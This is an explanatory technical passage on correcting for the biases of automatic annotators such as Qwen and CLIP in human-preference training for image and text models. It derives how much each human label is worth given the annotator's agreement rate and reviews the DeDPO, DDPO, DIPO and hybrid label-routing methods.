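One explanation is that Gemini shares some of Qwen's preferences. Pham and colleagues found that where Qwen and people disagreed, Qwen tended to choose images in the requested style, while people often chose a more realistic image even if it left out details or wasn't the painting the prompt asked for. The corrected model's images also matched small details in the prompts more closely than images from the model trained only on human labels. Pham and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it could also mean that some of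 Qwen's bias remained after the correction.

### What a cheap annotator adds to each human label

Pham and colleagues don't calculate how many human labels the automatic ones can replace, but we can derive a limit for a simple average. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer one generator's images to another's, and the true answer is about half. Code each label as +1 or −1, and assume that the annotator also chooses each side half the time. A corrected estimate of the average human label is

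$$\hat\mu = \bar z_H + \lambda\,(\bar{\hat z}_{\text{all}} - \bar{\hat z}_H)$$

where $\bar z_H$ and $\bar{\hat z}_H$ are the average human and automatic labels on the $n$ pairs that people labelled, and $\bar{\hat z}_{\text{all}}$ is the average automatic label on all pairs. The number $\lambda$ is the weight given to the annotator. The loss in *DeDPO* corresponds to a weight of 1, and a weight of 0 ignores the annotator.

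If the annotator agrees with people on a share $p$ of pairs, the product $z\hat z$ is +1 with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise, so its average is $\rho = 2p - 1$. With a very large number of automatic labels, nearly all the noise comes from the human-labelled sample:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(z - \lambda \hat z)}{n} = \frac{1 - 2\lambda\rho + \lambda^2}{n}$$

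The best weight is $\lambda = \rho$, which gives a variance of $(1 - \rho^2)/n$. Human labels alone have a variance of $1/n$, so the annotator makes each human label worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - (2p - 1)^2}$$

ordinary human labels. With a weight of 1, the variance is $4(1-p)/n$, and each human label is worth $1/[4(1-p)]$.

| Agreement with people | Best weight | Worth of a human label, best weight | Worth of a human label, weight of 1 |
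|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 59% | 0.18 | 1.03 | 0.61 |
| 65% | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 2.78 | 2.50 |

An annotator that agrees with people 50% of the time adds nothing, and using it at full weight halves the value of the human labels. CLIP's best result in the tests by Ma and colleagues was 65% agreement, which would add at most 10% to that value. At full weight, any annotator with less than 75% agreement makes the estimate noisier than using the human labels alone.

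The limits should apply roughly to DPO too, because at the start of training each label only sets the direction of its pair's gradient. A developer can use the human-labelled pairs to measure $p$, the share of automatic labels that agree with the human ones, and multiply both terms that contain automatic labels by $2p - 1$. Any fixed weight leaves the loss unbiased, because those two terms cancel on average.

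By this estimate, Qwen makes 1,250 human labels worth at most about 1,950, which saves at most about $350 at 50 cents per human label. Qwen's labels therefore probably didn't replace 3,750 human ones. The PickScores on FiFA were more likely almost the same because the extra human labels added little that PickScore measures. On HPDv2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 21.61 with either 1,250 or 5,000 human labels. When Pham and colleagues enlarged the dataset from 5,000 to 100,000 pairs and kept a quarter of the labels human, the corrected score went from 21.91 to 21.87.

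Agreement of 80% may also be hard to reach on other images. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model of about the same size, agreed with people on 67.2% of pairs in HPDv3 and 57.6% in MM-RewardBench2, another test with image pairs. GPT-5 agreed on 72.4% and 70.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 76.6% and 75.1%. Only Gemini passed 75% on both, so a developer using either of the other two should reduce the annotator's weight.

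### The same correction for text

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this correction to language models. They connect it to prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a few measurements with many predictions. Their version, DDPO, also allows the human-labelled pairs to come from a different source, such as a public dataset. Each of those pairs then gets a weight of

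$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is the model that wrote the automatically labelled answers and $\pi_{\text{Hum}}$ is the one that wrote the human-labelled answers. If $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is half as likely to write one answer and three times as likely to write the other, the weight is 1.5. Long answers could be a problem. A difference of only 1% per token becomes a factor of about 145 over 500 tokens, and two such answers would give a weight of about 21,000. A few pairs could then dominate the correction.

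The DDPO experiments don't test this reweighting, because the human-labelled pairs come from the same dataset as the rest. In most of the experiments, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the original labels to imitate an AI annotator, then restored the original labels for a fifth of the pairs. In the last row of the next table, a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, labelled the pairs, and the larger Qwen3-30B was used in place of human labellers. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs. The percentages in the table are win rates, against the untrained model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

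| Task | Before DPO | Mixed labels | Corrected labels | All original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI annotator | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction clearly beat simply mixing the labels. But Xia and colleagues didn't train a model on the original labels alone, which covered a fifth of the pairs, so the results don't show that the AI labels were useful at all. The human labels alone might have done better, because agreement was about 60%, and at that level a full-weight correction makes each human label worth only about 0.63 of one used alone. Language models or a sentiment classifier did all the judging, and in the last row Qwen3-30B both supplied the "human" labels and judged the results.

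The second method, DIPO, directly estimates how often people would prefer the new model's answers to the old one's, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model, and subtracts the annotator's estimated bias. A variant called DIPO+ adds a second estimate based only on human labels, which is roughly equivalent to halving the annotator's usual weight. DIPO+ raised the win rate from 87.4% to 89.6% on film reviews and from 71.7% to 77.6% on summaries, but only from 60.3% to 60.5% on dialogue. The benefit of a lower weight is consistent with the calculation above, where the best weight at 60% agreement is only 0.2. The extra term also weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model, which may account for some of the gain.

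Without human labels, a developer has to guess which of the annotator's preferences are biases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) gives an example of a wrong guess. On a set of machine-written summaries, length correlated with the human score at 0.79. Removing the judge's preference for length lowered the share of the best summaries that the judge recovered, from 0.52 to 0.43. A correction based on human labels avoids this mistake because it keeps the preferences that people share.

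### Choosing which pairs people should label

*DeDPO* uses a random sample of human labels, but some pairs probably benefit more than others from a person's attention. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes a method from the research institute Ai2 for deciding which pairs to send to people and which to a language model:

1. Ai2 collected both human and GPT-4 labels for more than 10,000 pairs, the MultiPref dataset.
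2. The researchers trained reward models on different mixes of these labels and tested each one on RewardBench.
3. They fitted a quadratic regression that predicts the RewardBench score from the kinds of pair that people labelled, based on features such as the length of the prompt or the similarity of the two answers.
4. The regression scores many possible mixes without further training, and the developer uses the one with the highest prediction.

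On MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels produced a better reward model than human labels alone, and Miranda reports similar results on three other datasets. At 50 cents each, buying 3,700 human labels instead of 10,000 would save $3,150. The savings apply only to later datasets, because fitting the regression requires both kinds of label and many trained reward models.

Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex requirements. Miranda suggests that simple pairs may not need human labels and that very complex ones may be just as hard for people as for a model. The researchers chose the mixes to do well on RewardBench and evaluated them on the same benchmark. The *AIR* experiment showed that RewardBench scores don't always predict which labels will train the better chatbot.

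The corrected loss assumes that people labelled a random sample, and routing the hardest pairs to them violates that assumption. For example, people might label the hardest 1,250 of 5,000 pairs, with the annotator right on 60% of those and 90% of the rest. If people would prefer image 1 in every pair, the human-labelled targets average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and the others average 0.9. The overall average is about 1.23 instead of 1, because the correction assumes the annotator is wrong as often on the easy pairs as on the hard ones.

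A developer can use both methods by treating the router's mix of human and AI labels as a single annotator. People would then label a separate random sample of all the pairs, and the correction would use only that sample.
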